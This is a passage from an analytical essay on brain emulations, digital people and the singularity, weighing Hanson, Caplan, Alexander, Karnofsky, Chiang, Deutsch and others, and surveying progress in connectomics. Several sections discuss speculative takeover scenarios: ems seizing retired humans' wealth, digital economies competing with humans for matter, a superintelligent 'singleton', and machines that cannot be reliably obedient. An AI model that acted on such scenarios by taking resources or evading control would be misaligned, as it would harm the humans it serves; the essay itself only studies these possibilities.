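Growth could fall well between the two economists' forecasts. If one indispensable input could double only once a year, the economy could not double faster than that for long, but it would still be doubling 15 times as fast as it does today. Caplan is right that the growth rate would not even double only if bottlenecks kept the doubling time above about seven years, even though fast ems would have a thousand years in each calendar year to look for ways round them. His one-in-a-million estimate looks overconfident, given the two earlier jumps.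 But Hanson's figure of one month requires mines, power stations and building permits to keep pace with computer factories, and neither of his arguments shows that they would.

### Would the copies behave like people?

Hanson predicts how ems would live by assuming they would act as humans do in similar situations. Caplan objects that employers would copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics with little personal life, and treat the copies as slaves. At least 90 per cent of the book's details would then be wrong, according to an answer that Hanson quotes in *My Questions For Bryan*. Hanson replies that most of the details, including low wages and fast growth, don't depend on how robot-like the ems are, at least within the normal range of human personalities.

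Hanson is right about wages and growth, because any willing and capable worker who can be copied cheaply would have the same effect on both, whether or not she had friends. Caplan's objection is stronger against the chapters on love, religion and politics. It also bears on how human-like the minds would be, since a million copies of someone who wants only to work would be faithful copies of a human but have nothing like the usual human balance of motives.

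They also disagree about slavery. Caplan thinks that owners would threaten ems with pain, because ems could not quit, and points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked quickly and well in fear of execution. Hanson replies that slaves have rarely been very productive, and that nobody gets the best work from the few hundred most productive people alive today by threatening to torture them. One weapons programme is weak evidence for Caplan's view. But the people in Hanson's example are free to leave their jobs, and ems might not be.

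Hanson allows for tweaks to em minds, such as one that suppresses sexual desire, but Alexander worries that employers would go much further. They could simulate a stimulant that acts on only one part of the brain, without harming a body, and restore the em from a backup if anything went wrong. They could also control an em's reward centre directly, so that the em would never want to think about anything except its current task. He expects that ems would end up "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". He sees almost no interesting difference between that world and what he calls the Ascended Economy, in which companies run by algorithms trade with each other and no humans are involved.

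In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind may discover a problem that a focused one would miss. Love and friendship help people work together. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays, is exactly the sort of person who would be worth copying more or less unchanged in an em economy.

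This is a good reason to expect crude edits to fail, but it is less convincing about careful ones. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that one slight improvement to an em would be enough for its copies to take over an industry. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, an em that does the same work with 10 per cent less computing can underbid all its rivals. The low wages in Hanson's scenario would create a strong incentive to remove whatever parts of a human mind the job doesn't need.

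Hanson's main defence is that editing would be too difficult. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), he compares the brain to decades-old "spaghetti code" whose original, readable program has been lost. But ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have a thousand years to study it in one calendar year, with as many identical copies for their experiments as they could afford. If they needed 200 years to learn how to redesign a mind, the fully human-like phase would end after about ten weeks of calendar time. Hanson could then be right about those first weeks and Alexander about the rest of the year.

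### Whether the retired humans would keep their wealth

Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ems would let humans live as rich retirees. We don't kill our own retirees and take their property, partly because doing so would threaten laws and financial institutions that everyone relies on. Ems would grow old and retire too, and might depend on the same institutions.

Caplan replied with a calculation. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, he wrote, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 per cent, because ems would experience millennia in that time. The chance that it happens at least once in n generations is

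1 − 0.995<sup>n</sup>,

which reaches 39 per cent when n is 100. At 1,000 times human speed, however, a calendar year contains 100 generations only if each lasts ten years. Generations of 30 years would make the risk about 15 per cent, and generations as long as a hundred-year career would make it about 5 per cent. Caplan's figure would be right for ems at about 3,000 times human speed with generations of 30 years.

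The figure of 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes a constant risk. The risk might fall as institutions prove themselves, or rise as humans become a smaller and stranger minority. Whatever the exact numbers, a risk that seems negligible over one em's lifetime can become serious for people outside within a year or two. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but replied that he had offered a hope and not a guarantee.

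Caplan's two main criticisms partly weaken each other, as he acknowledges. If employers chose ems for their docility, as he expects, those ems would pose little threat to anyone's property. Hutter describes a danger that depends less on motives. People outside a virtual world can safely watch while its computers become more efficient within a fixed amount of matter, but they soon have to compete with it for resources if it grows by turning more and more matter into computers. An economy that doubles by building more hardware grows mostly in the second way. Hanson expects ems to leave most of the Earth to humans, but only "for a while".

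### Digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Hanson's details. *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* (Karnofsky, 2021) is part of his series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. He assumes that digital people are just like us, except that computers can copy them, run them at different speeds and place them in virtual surroundings. He credits *The Age of Em* with inspiring much of the essay, but finds the book too specific in many places and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with the one it describes.

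*The Duplicator* isolates the effect of copying by imagining a machine that makes instant copies of people. It argues that for much of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This loop made growth accelerate until richer families began to have fewer children, and growth became roughly steady. Instant copying would restore the loop by letting the population grow with resources again.

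Karnofsky gives a numerical example. A hundred people produce one unit of goods each, ten units pay for one more copy, and the hundred people's ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent a year. If the flow of ideas keeps pace with the population, output first doubles in a little over four years, then in about three, then in less than two and a half, even though no one becomes any cleverer. He thinks a real economy with such a machine could eventually double every year or even every month before it reached physical limits.

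Hanson and Karnofsky both expect an economic explosion from a growing number of minds alone, but through different mechanisms. Hanson's economy grows at a fast but steady rate, mainly by adding workers and machines, and needs few new ideas. Karnofsky's accelerates because a larger population has more ideas. He notes that this requires the population to grow faster than ideas become harder to find. Hanson sees three eras of steady growth in history, with jumps between them, while Karnofsky sees one long acceleration that stopped when birth rates fell. Karnofsky acknowledges an open debate about whether the data fit his reading.

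Karnofsky also responds to Caplan's point about bottlenecks by arguing that digital people would not have to do every job, only the ones needed to make more computers. They could design the chips and solar panels themselves and direct robots in the mines and factories. A shortage of good robots could still hold them back, so his argument only narrows the bottlenecks to those in the supply chain for computers.

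He expects more than the economy to change. Someone considering meditation could have a copy try it for several years at high speed and then ask the copy about it. Social scientists could compare two versions of one person who differed in a single choice, which no experiment can do now. A government that controlled a virtual world could program that world to return to an earlier state whenever the government's rule was in danger, and might stay in power for as long as the computers kept running. These changes don't require a mind better than ours, and they would affect human life at least as much as the singularity does in many accounts.

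Karnofsky, like Alexander, doubts that the resemblance would last. In his *Digital People FAQ*, he considers it reasonably likely that digital people would be quite different from today's humans from the start or soon after.

### After a year or two

Hanson expects the age of ems to last only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as one to two thousand years. One of his calculations, in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, suggests how it might end. He supposes that AI of the usual kind would take three centuries to reach human level at the present pace, and that the economy would double twenty times in that period. If ems arrived halfway through and AI research sped up in proportion to the economy, the remaining ten doublings would take only ten months, so AI not copied from human minds could match human workers within a year of the em economy's start. For the ems,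 those months would still be at least ten centuries, which Hanson considers plenty of time for an era worth studying.

Hanson does not claim to know whether it would end that way. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that humans and retired ems would care greatly about what came next. He said it would be "something else", adding, "I know not what".

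## Arguments that one picture excludes the other

Hanson's scenario includes both pictures, with human-like workers first and something unknown afterwards. Other writers doubt that one future could include both. Some expect machines to become superhuman without any period when human-like minds matter, and others think such minds could never produce a singularity. These arguments might show that the pictures contradict each other, that a future with both is unlikely, or only that one would have to come before the other.

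### Would progress pause at the human level?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the village idiot and Einstein would be at almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds, though people imagine them at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. Their brains have the same parts and are nearly the same size. Researchers who had raised AI from the level of a mouse to that of the village idiot would have only a short distance left to Einstein, and no reason to stop there. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares AI to a train that probably won't even slow down at "Humanville Station". If they are right, human-level machines might be the most capable ones for only a few weeks or months, which is too short for the careers and friendships that the gradual picture describes.

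On particular tasks, though, the range of human ability has usually been wide. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, measured how long the best programs took to advance from one level of human ability to another.

| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
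| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Image classification | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Image classification is the exception. In the ImageNet test, a program may guess five categories for each image and gets credit if any is right. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs needed over 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one. They kept improving for the remaining five years of the study. Go programs also kept improving after 2017, when they became superhuman according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Bostrom and Yudkowsky are therefore right that progress doesn't stop at the human level, but AI has often taken decades to pass through the human range.

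Practice is probably one reason for the wide range. A grandmaster and a beginner have very similar brains, but the grandmaster has spent many thousands of hours at the board. Machines can practise much faster. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, played only against itself, and after three days could beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In that time it crossed the human range in Go, which had taken the field over 30 years.

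The longer of these two times determines how long people would live alongside machines of roughly human ability, since nobody works with a half-trained program. But that time depends on the pace of research. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast, a 30-year crossing would take three years.

Recent cases suggest that some crossings are already short. On the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 matched a well-educated adult in mathematics in 2025. By the summer of 2026, Noah Smith could cite an AI's disproof of a conjecture that had been open for 87 years. The crossing may have taken longer than the year between these results, because GPT-5 got full marks and so may already have been above the adult level. The start of a crossing is also often hard to date because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out, researchers test some programs only against experts, so nobody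 knows when those programs overtook ordinary people.

Li and colleagues' test of awareness fits Yudkowsky's picture better than the board games do, because the human groups scored close together compared with the models. The averages for high-school students and engineers were four points apart, while the best language model scored almost nine points above the median model. However, group averages don't show how much individuals differ.

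Machines also cross the range of human ability at different times in different tasks. Computers became superhuman at chess in the 1990s and still can't do many jobs that an average adult can. Machines have therefore been better than us at some things and worse at others for decades. This is long enough for them to live and work among us, but a machine with such uneven strengths does not have a human-like range of abilities. Machine learning might reach superintelligence without ever producing a mind that is about as good as a person at everything.

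The argument that AI progress has no natural stopping point at the human level makes it unlikely that human-level machines would remain the best for long, especially once AI does most AI research. It doesn't show that human-like minds could not exist, or that they would disappear once other machines surpassed them. Brain emulation does have a natural stopping point, which is the ability of the person whose brain it copies. Weaker machines can also remain in use after the best ones pass the human level. Chess programs that make beginners' mistakes are still available because some customers prefer them.

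### How far brain emulation has got

Someone who accepts that people could copy a brain may still expect machine learning to reach superintelligence first. The main evidence is how much work remains on emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes this work in detail and estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

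They call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model that matches only the outputs is a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make up a memory of it. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

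To build an emulation, researchers need a wiring diagram of the brain (a connectome), recordings of its neurons at work, and a computer model that fits both. They have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals, including ten roundworms (about 300 neurons each) and several fruit flies (about 140,000 neurons per brain). The largest densely reconstructed piece of a mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain. Proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

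Recordings are further behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell them apart. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in the worm and about 1 per cent of those in a mouse. Wiring is easier in one respect, because technicians can take as long as they like to map a dead brain, whereas recordings require a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that researchers will have to work out how neurons in large brains behave from their structure and chemistry, which no one yet knows how to do reliably.

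Most existing models also leave out learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong, compares them to language models with frozen weights. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, and GPT-5 has much the same weakness. The memo also warns that small errors in the rules of learning could change a person as long-term drug use does, leaving them recognisable but with different emotions and habits.

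The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm diagram, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a whole mouse brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), thinks three advances have since cut the price of a mouse diagram to the low hundreds of millions of dollars or less. Technicians can now swell brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its connections. They can also label each neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins. Google's PATHFINDER program reduces the need for human proofreading about 80-fold. Even so, the price would have to fall to about a cent per neuron for a human diagram to cost around $1 billion.

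Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years, a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later and the costs could be ten times higher. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic person rather than a copy of a particular person with a job and friendships.

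### A year of fish and flies

The field made progress in 2026. The Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google recorded brain activity in a six-day-old zebrafish while it behaved, then mapped the wiring of the same animal's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes this as the first wiring diagram of a whole vertebrate brain, though proofreaders had not finished checking it, a job that will take about 35 person-years in total. In September, Janelia and Google published a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. According to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, the map has over 166,000 neurons, and within days a programmer had connected a simulation of it to the video game Doom. The experiment does not show a fly playing Doom, because the programmer chose which neurons would move the player and fire the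 gun.

Simulations have also grown. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that in late 2025 a team ran a model of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Size is a poor guide to progress here. A Chinese team had already simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, in 2024, but it extrapolated the wiring from a coarse scan of one author's brain. Schons notes that the simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time.

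In March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems announced that his company had "uploaded a fruit fly". The company's video shows a virtual fly that finds food, cleans dust off itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in a simplified model of the fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and turns it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, which engineers had already trained to imitate real flies, then move the body.

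*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) objects that the controllers produce most of the behaviour. A three-line script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. In August 2026, Tuthill and three colleagues supported this point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm to the virtual body of a fly and trained a neural network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and its nervous system contains nothing about walking. Convincing behaviour was therefore no evidence that the brain model was right. Critics raised the same difficulty about Centaur and human choices.

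Running a human emulation would be expensive even with a perfect scan. The LessWrong memo estimates that one emulation at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the processors that AI companies use. At 20,000 processors per emulation, all such processors in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 people. If each processor cost a dollar an hour, an emulated programmer would cost $20,000 an hour. If that price halved every two years, it would reach the $50 an hour that a human programmer might earn in about 17 years. Hanson's economy could not begin until then.

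The memo concludes that emulation is unlikely to come before AGI. Even if superintelligent AI took over the research, the memo estimates that emulation would take at least six months, and more realistically over a year. Tracing neurons would become almost free, but chemicals would still take weeks to work through tissue, neurons in a dish would still take months to mature, and a cautious team would still test the method on mice first. The memo's author relied heavily on the AI model Claude for the calculations, and several inputs are guesses, but the broad conclusion agrees with Schons's dates.

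On this evidence, machine learning will probably reach human-level AI well before anyone emulates a human brain. Emulation would still be possible, and superhuman machines might achieve it within a few years if people wanted them to. But the evidence makes an age of ems as Hanson describes it unlikely, because his scenario requires other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrive.

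### Hanson's bets

Hanson has bet money on his expectation, against Joshua Fox. They agreed to settle the bet when artificial minds of at least human level first control more computing power than biological humans do, counting human brains as computers. Fox pays if emulations then control more of the artificial minds' computing power than other AI does, and Hanson pays if other AI controls more. The stake is whatever $3,000 invested in an American stock index fund will be worth by then. In doubtful cases, they agreed to ask whether the winning AI is closer to a copy of one person's brain cells or to the general algorithms in AI journals.

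Hanson gave an economic reason for expecting emulation first. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have accumulated a huge number of small adjustments to their surroundings. Designing a replacement for any of them from scratch would be extremely expensive, so people adapt the old one or find a way to transfer its details. Hanson considered the human mind one of the most intricate systems of this kind, and the world economy has adapted to many of its details. He therefore expected any new kind of mind that could inherit those details in full to have a strong advantage.

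Forecasters expect Robin Hanson to lose a later bet with Matthew Barnett about whether ems will arrive before AGI that engineers build from scratch. Barnett put the question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, under the title *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In autumn 2024 the community forecast, with 71 participants, put Hanson's chance at 3 per cent. They also gave a 1 per cent chance to his prediction that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than a billion dollars before 2025. Hanson has also been cautious about progress towards ems. He advises Eon Systems, and according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he reposted a fellow adviser's complaint that the company should not have claimed an upload without very good evidence.

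Hanson's premise has held up better than his conclusion. Language models absorbed an enormous amount of detail from human writing, including grammar, manners, legal reasoning and the layout of an invoice, instead of relying on programmers to reinvent the human mind piece by piece. That detail is a large part of why they fit so easily into offices designed for people. Hanson allowed for "new frameworks to allow the transfer of most detail from old systems", but he assumed that the detail would have to come from brains. Much of it was available in text, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a brain scan.

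### Tools without opinions

A third reason to expect no human-like minds is that few people would pay for them. Naam asks whether anyone would want a self-driving car that might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods or ask for a raise. He expects buyers to prefer a car that drives extremely well and has no wishes. The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, on whose blog Naam's essay first appeared, made a similar argument in *Three Arguments Against the Singularity* (2011). He wanted machines that understand speech and can take a hint, but not a robot housekeeper that spends the day watching television.

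Naam also thinks ethical questions would slow research a great deal. If an AI could feel, its makers would have to ask whether switching it off was murder and whether it had a right to privacy or a vote. He thinks few investors or universities would want to deal with such questions.

This argument applies to human-like motives and feelings, but not to human-like behaviour. Naam expects strong demand for "the semblance of sentience". He thinks buyers would like an AI secretary that can follow complicated instructions and deal with other people on their behalf, but would prefer it to be "all artifice".

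The argument also assumes that makers can build a talented machine without giving it a will of its own. The physicist David Deutsch denies this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He argues that a machine able to create new explanations would have to be able to reject what its makers told it, as any good scientist must, so it could not be reliably obedient. If he is right, buyers who wanted an inventive machine would have to accept one with its own opinions. The evidence so far is at best mixed for Deutsch's view. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision, which suggests that much research does not require an independent will. He could reply that none of this work requires the kind of creativity he means.

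People other than employers might also buy emulations. A dying person might pay for one to go on living, and a family might pay to keep a parent. Schons lists scientific uses, such as testing psychiatric treatments on a model brain before giving them to patients. A generic emulation would be enough for this, and it would be useful because it reacted as a human does. These markets might be much smaller than the market for labour, but even with only a few thousand emulations, digital minds would exist among us.

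Naam and Stross thus give a good reason to expect human-like motives to be rare among working machines, but they don't show that such motives conflict with a singularity. Their argument leaves room for a singularity without digital people, because an obedient tool could be very good at designing better obedient tools. Naam rejects that possibility for a separate reason, which is that he thinks each improvement would be harder than the last.

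### Human-like without a brain scan

The stopping-place argument, the slow progress of emulation and the demand for tools all need to be reconsidered if AI can become human-like by learning from human writing. This would be an alternative to both copying a brain and building an alien mind. Companies have already used machine learning to make programs that can pass for people in a short typed conversation.

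A model trained this way can surpass human ability and still behave like a human. It might keep the vocabulary, humour and courtesy it learned from people after overtaking them in mathematics, just as a professor can chat normally with a neighbour who knows far less. So Bostrom and Yudkowsky could be right that AI will stay at the human level only briefly, and machines with human manners could still remain common for much longer.

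The reply applies even more directly to the argument that machine learning will outpace emulation. If the system that arrives first learned from us, its success would end only the kind of human-like AI that copies a brain. The preference for tools is no obstacle either, since a chatbot provides roughly the semblance Naam thought people would buy.

How far this reply succeeds depends on which resemblance to humans matters. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings, and says that language models are not models of the brain even when they finish a sentence as a person would. Their abilities are uneven, and their motives are an open question. Someone who hoped for colleagues with a person's inner life would not get them merely because a program had learned to sound like a person.

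The resemblance might also fade. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which rewards it for matching people. They can then train it on problems with checkable answers, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid, which rewards any method that works. A model trained mostly on such problems could drift away from human ways of thinking while still sounding human to customers. The reply refutes the claim that a singularity would leave no period of human-like behaviour, because that period has already begun. It doesn't show how long the period would last or whether the likeness would ever extend beyond behaviour.

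### Minds that need an upbringing

Other writers argue that AIs with minds like ours could not produce a singularity. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about digients, digital beings that a company sells as pets and that start out with the minds of small children. The company fails and most owners lose interest, but a few people keep raising their digients for years, which badly harms their careers and relationships. The main character, Ana, a former zookeeper, concludes that common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to acquire. Her reason is that "experience is algorithmically incompressible", meaning that no program can produce the result of a life without going through something equally long.

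If every human-like mind needs a childhood, a sudden explosion of such minds looks impossible, because someone has to be there throughout each mind's education, patiently answering questions. Chiang also complicates the argument from demand. A software company considers using the grown digients as workers, and Ana realises that it wants something that responds like a person but to which it owes nothing. She can't supply that, because the long upbringing that makes her digient capable also makes him someone with claims on her.

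One reply is that people would have to raise a digital mind only once. A company could raise a thousand digital children for twenty years, choose the most able and make a million copies overnight. In Chiang's novella, Ana recognises that copies might be cheap or even free. Her point is that each copy would still have lived the original's life. That matters a great deal for how we should treat the copies, but it wouldn't slow the copying.

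In his 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Chiang argues that creating many human-equivalent AIs might not help much. Only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, so we might have to create several thousand such AIs to get one that could. The Manhattan Project drew on the populations of two continents. To match the inventiveness of the whole human race, he suggests, we might need billions of AIs. He thinks human civilisation does improve itself, as people invent tools such as writing and mathematics that help others think, but across many minds and generations rather than inside one machine.

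This is a good objection to anyone who expects a single human-level AI to transform the world, but it is weaker once people can copy the successful AIs. A company that found one excellent physicist among several thousand candidates could copy it instead of searching for a second. Chiang could answer that a million copies of one physicist would share the same blind spots, and that science needs people who disagree. Copying a few hundred different originals, as Hanson imagines, would reduce that problem but not remove it.

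Speeding up a human-like AI is harder than copying one, because an upbringing involves other people. To a child running at 1,000 times human speed, a parent who took five seconds to answer a question would seem to take almost an hour and a half. Human parents therefore could not raise such a child, but digital adults could if they ran at the same speed and the family lived in a virtual world. The first generation would have to grow up at our pace, but the second could grow up much faster.

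If each new design of mind needs its own childhood, the speed at which the minds run makes an enormous difference. A hundredfold increase in intelligence by steps of 10 per cent takes 49 generations. With twenty years of upbringing for each, that is 980 years at human speed but just under one year at 1,000 times human speed. Chiang's argument is strongest for skills that can't be learned in a virtual world. For those, the 980 years might shrink very little, because a faster mind would still have to wait for physical events, as a fast surgeon has to wait for her patients to heal.

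Not every human-like mind needs to be raised, either. An emulation of an adult would start with what that adult had learned growing up. A language model gets much of what it knows from records of millions of people's lives, and it takes months to train, not decades. It is doubtful that this gives it the common sense Ana means, but it shows that a mind can acquire at least some of what experience teaches without living through it. Chiang's claim, if true, mostly means that a slow period in which people raise the first digital minds would have to come before any rapid one.

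### If human thought is already universal

Deutsch offers the only argument here that would make the two pictures contradict each other in the strict sense. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that no mind could think in a way that is higher than ours:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. People can create explanations, and nothing explicable lies permanently beyond this ability. Deutsch therefore calls people "universal explainers".
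3. Another mind could therefore exceed ours only in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with computers, notebooks and patience.

He thinks that denying this means claiming that part of the world is inexplicable to us in principle, which he considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural. On his view, a machine that could create explanations would be a person in every important sense and human-like in what it could understand. He also holds that a superintelligence as far above us as we are above mice could not exist.

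The first step is sound but proves little by itself. A mouse's brain is probably no more than a computer of the ordinary class either, as Chalmers pointed out in his reply to Bringsjord, and a mouse can't do physics. The argument depends on the second step, which Deutsch supports with the success of science. Science has explained things our ancestors' brains never had to deal with, from the insides of stars to the structure of atoms. That record shows human understanding reaches much further than anyone might have expected. But any explanations people can't find would be missing from the record, so it can't show that there are none.

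Following a program is also different from understanding it. Someone who carried out the steps of a superhuman mind's program by hand, without knowing what they meant, would eventually write down the mind's conclusions but might not understand them. John Searle used a similar case, in which a man follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese, to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Deutsch would say that people come to understand hard ideas by building them up from simpler ones, not by blind calculation. Students learn quantum mechanics this way, but nobody has proved that every idea can be broken into pieces small enough for a human mind to grasp.

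Even if Deutsch is right, "given enough time" could mean a very long time. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation built from fairly simple model neurons would need 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. A person doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to work through one second of the emulation's thought. The person could use computers to go faster, but the computers would then be doing the thinking.

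His argument therefore excludes only some kinds of singularity. It rules out a mind of superhuman quality, and with it the intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense. It also rules out a future that we could not understand even with unlimited time. The speed explosion and a jump in economic growth remain possible, because neither needs minds cleverer than ours. A million universal explainers at 1,000 times human speed would do a billion years of thinking in one calendar year. They could change human affairs beyond recognition without contradicting Deutsch's premises.

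He would still be right that if no explanation is beyond humans in principle, the machines could teach the people left behind whatever they discovered, and those people could check it. But someone who lived for 80 years could not learn a theory that took 500 years to learn, unless that person became a digital mind too.

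## What is at stake and how likely each picture is

Since neither picture rules out the other, people who want to prepare for thinking machines have to decide how much attention each deserves. Most writers consider both how much a future would matter and how likely it is. Defenders of the singularity rely mainly on how much is at stake, and a similar argument can be made for digital minds that never become superintelligent.

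### A small chance of something vast

Chalmers thinks a singularity would be one of the most important events in the history of the planet. It might cure every known disease and end poverty, or it might end the human race. He argues that even a small chance of a singularity is reason to think about what forms it might take and whether we can influence it for the better.

Few people dispute that the effects would be large, but it is less certain that they would be permanent. Extinction would be permanent, but most other changes leave people time to notice and correct mistakes. As Thorstad explains, Bostrom expects a permanent change because he thinks superintelligence would emerge so quickly that one project would get far ahead of its rivals. Its superintelligence could then become a "singleton", a single decision-maker for the whole world. If the takeoff lasted decades, rivals and governments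 would have time to respond. Someone who doubts a fast takeoff should therefore expect lower stakes as well as a lower probability.

Large stakes also aren't enough to determine whether to speed up the singularity or hold it back. Thorstad recalls that the young Yudkowsky founded an institute to bring the singularity about sooner, and in 2001 called reaching it as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". Yudkowsky later became, with Bostrom, one of the best-known defenders of the view that superintelligence might destroy us. He thought the stakes were enormous both times but drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

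Philosophers use a story called Pascal's mugging to ask how small a chance can be before this kind of argument leads to absurd conclusions. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow by magic. You put the chance he is telling the truth at one in a trillion, so he promises something worth ten trillion times as much as the wallet. If you simply multiply value by probability, you should hand over the wallet. Choosing a lower probability wouldn't help, because he can always promise more. The same reasoning would support any fantasy with a big enough reward, including a second stranger's promise to pay you for refusing the first.

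One response is to ignore chances below some threshold, though nobody has a convincing account of where the threshold should be. Another is to argue that a promise becomes less likely to be true as the promised reward grows, which is similar to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. Either way, a defender of the singularity who has evidence for a 5 per cent chance is in a very different position from the mugger, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks. A defender who says the singularity would matter even at one in a trillion is relying only on the size of the promised reward, as the mugger does.

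The chance that any one person's effort changes the outcome is much smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a singularity has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and that one researcher's career has a one-in-a-million chance of turning a bad singularity into a good one. The career would then have a one-in-20-million chance of making the difference. Despite the small probability, this is closer to voting than to the mugging. Millions of votes together decide an election, even though a single vote hardly ever does. Similarly, a society deciding whether to fund the work can reasonably consider what all the researchers might achieve together.

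### What a low probability takes away

Thorstad thinks the evidence about self-improvement justifies only low confidence in a singularity, though he doesn't give a figure. He then considers which plans would be less urgent as a result. Some people are considering paying a company to preserve their brains until someone can upload them. Those who expect a singularity soon might even choose to do this while still alive, although the procedure would kill them. But the later the singularity comes, the more likely the company is to go out of business first. Thorstad also discusses windfall clauses, under which AI companies would agree to share profits above a certain level. He thinks these are important in any case, but much less urgent without a singularity.

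Thorstad also thinks that without a singularity, it is harder to argue that AI threatens an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Machines might then have to rely on ordinary powers such as hacking, money and influence. He notes growing agreement that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of causing an existential catastrophe. So showing that AI could fire missiles or wreck an economy isn't enough to show that it threatens one.

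The critics also complain that speculation takes effort away from problems we already have. Thorstad quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which lamented a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes" of AI research. His own examples of neglected issues are biased programs, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and disruption to jobs. He also says the singularity hypothesis has helped move charitable donations away from global health and development.

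The donations are his best example, because a donor can't give the same money twice. Attention is less clearly limited in this way, since researchers who learn to inspect the inside of a model can look for bias in a hiring program and for dangerous plans in a more powerful one. A lower probability also reduces the value of preparing only in proportion. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance from 50 per cent to 5 still has a tenth of the original reason to prepare, which may be plenty if the stakes are thousands of times those of ordinary problems. Thorstad's criticism is stronger when it also makes the outcome seem less permanent.

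### The moral case for digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that machines with conscious experiences and desires could have moral status, so their interests would matter for their own sake. Digital minds would be so easy to copy that they might soon outnumber us, and a harmful practice that began with one mind could then affect billions. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds "could produce a moral catastrophe".

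Shulman and Bostrom give the example of the software industry's habit of replacing old versions with new ones. A digital mind might be psychologically adult from its first moment and able to live for centuries, but its owner might delete it after a week because a better version had come out. If dying young is a serious loss for a person who could have lived longer, this practice would cause that loss on an enormous scale. They acknowledge, however, that an exact copy may not be a separate person. If it isn't, Hanson's plumber, who sends out a thousand copies each morning and keeps one, loses 999 short memories a day rather than 999 lives.

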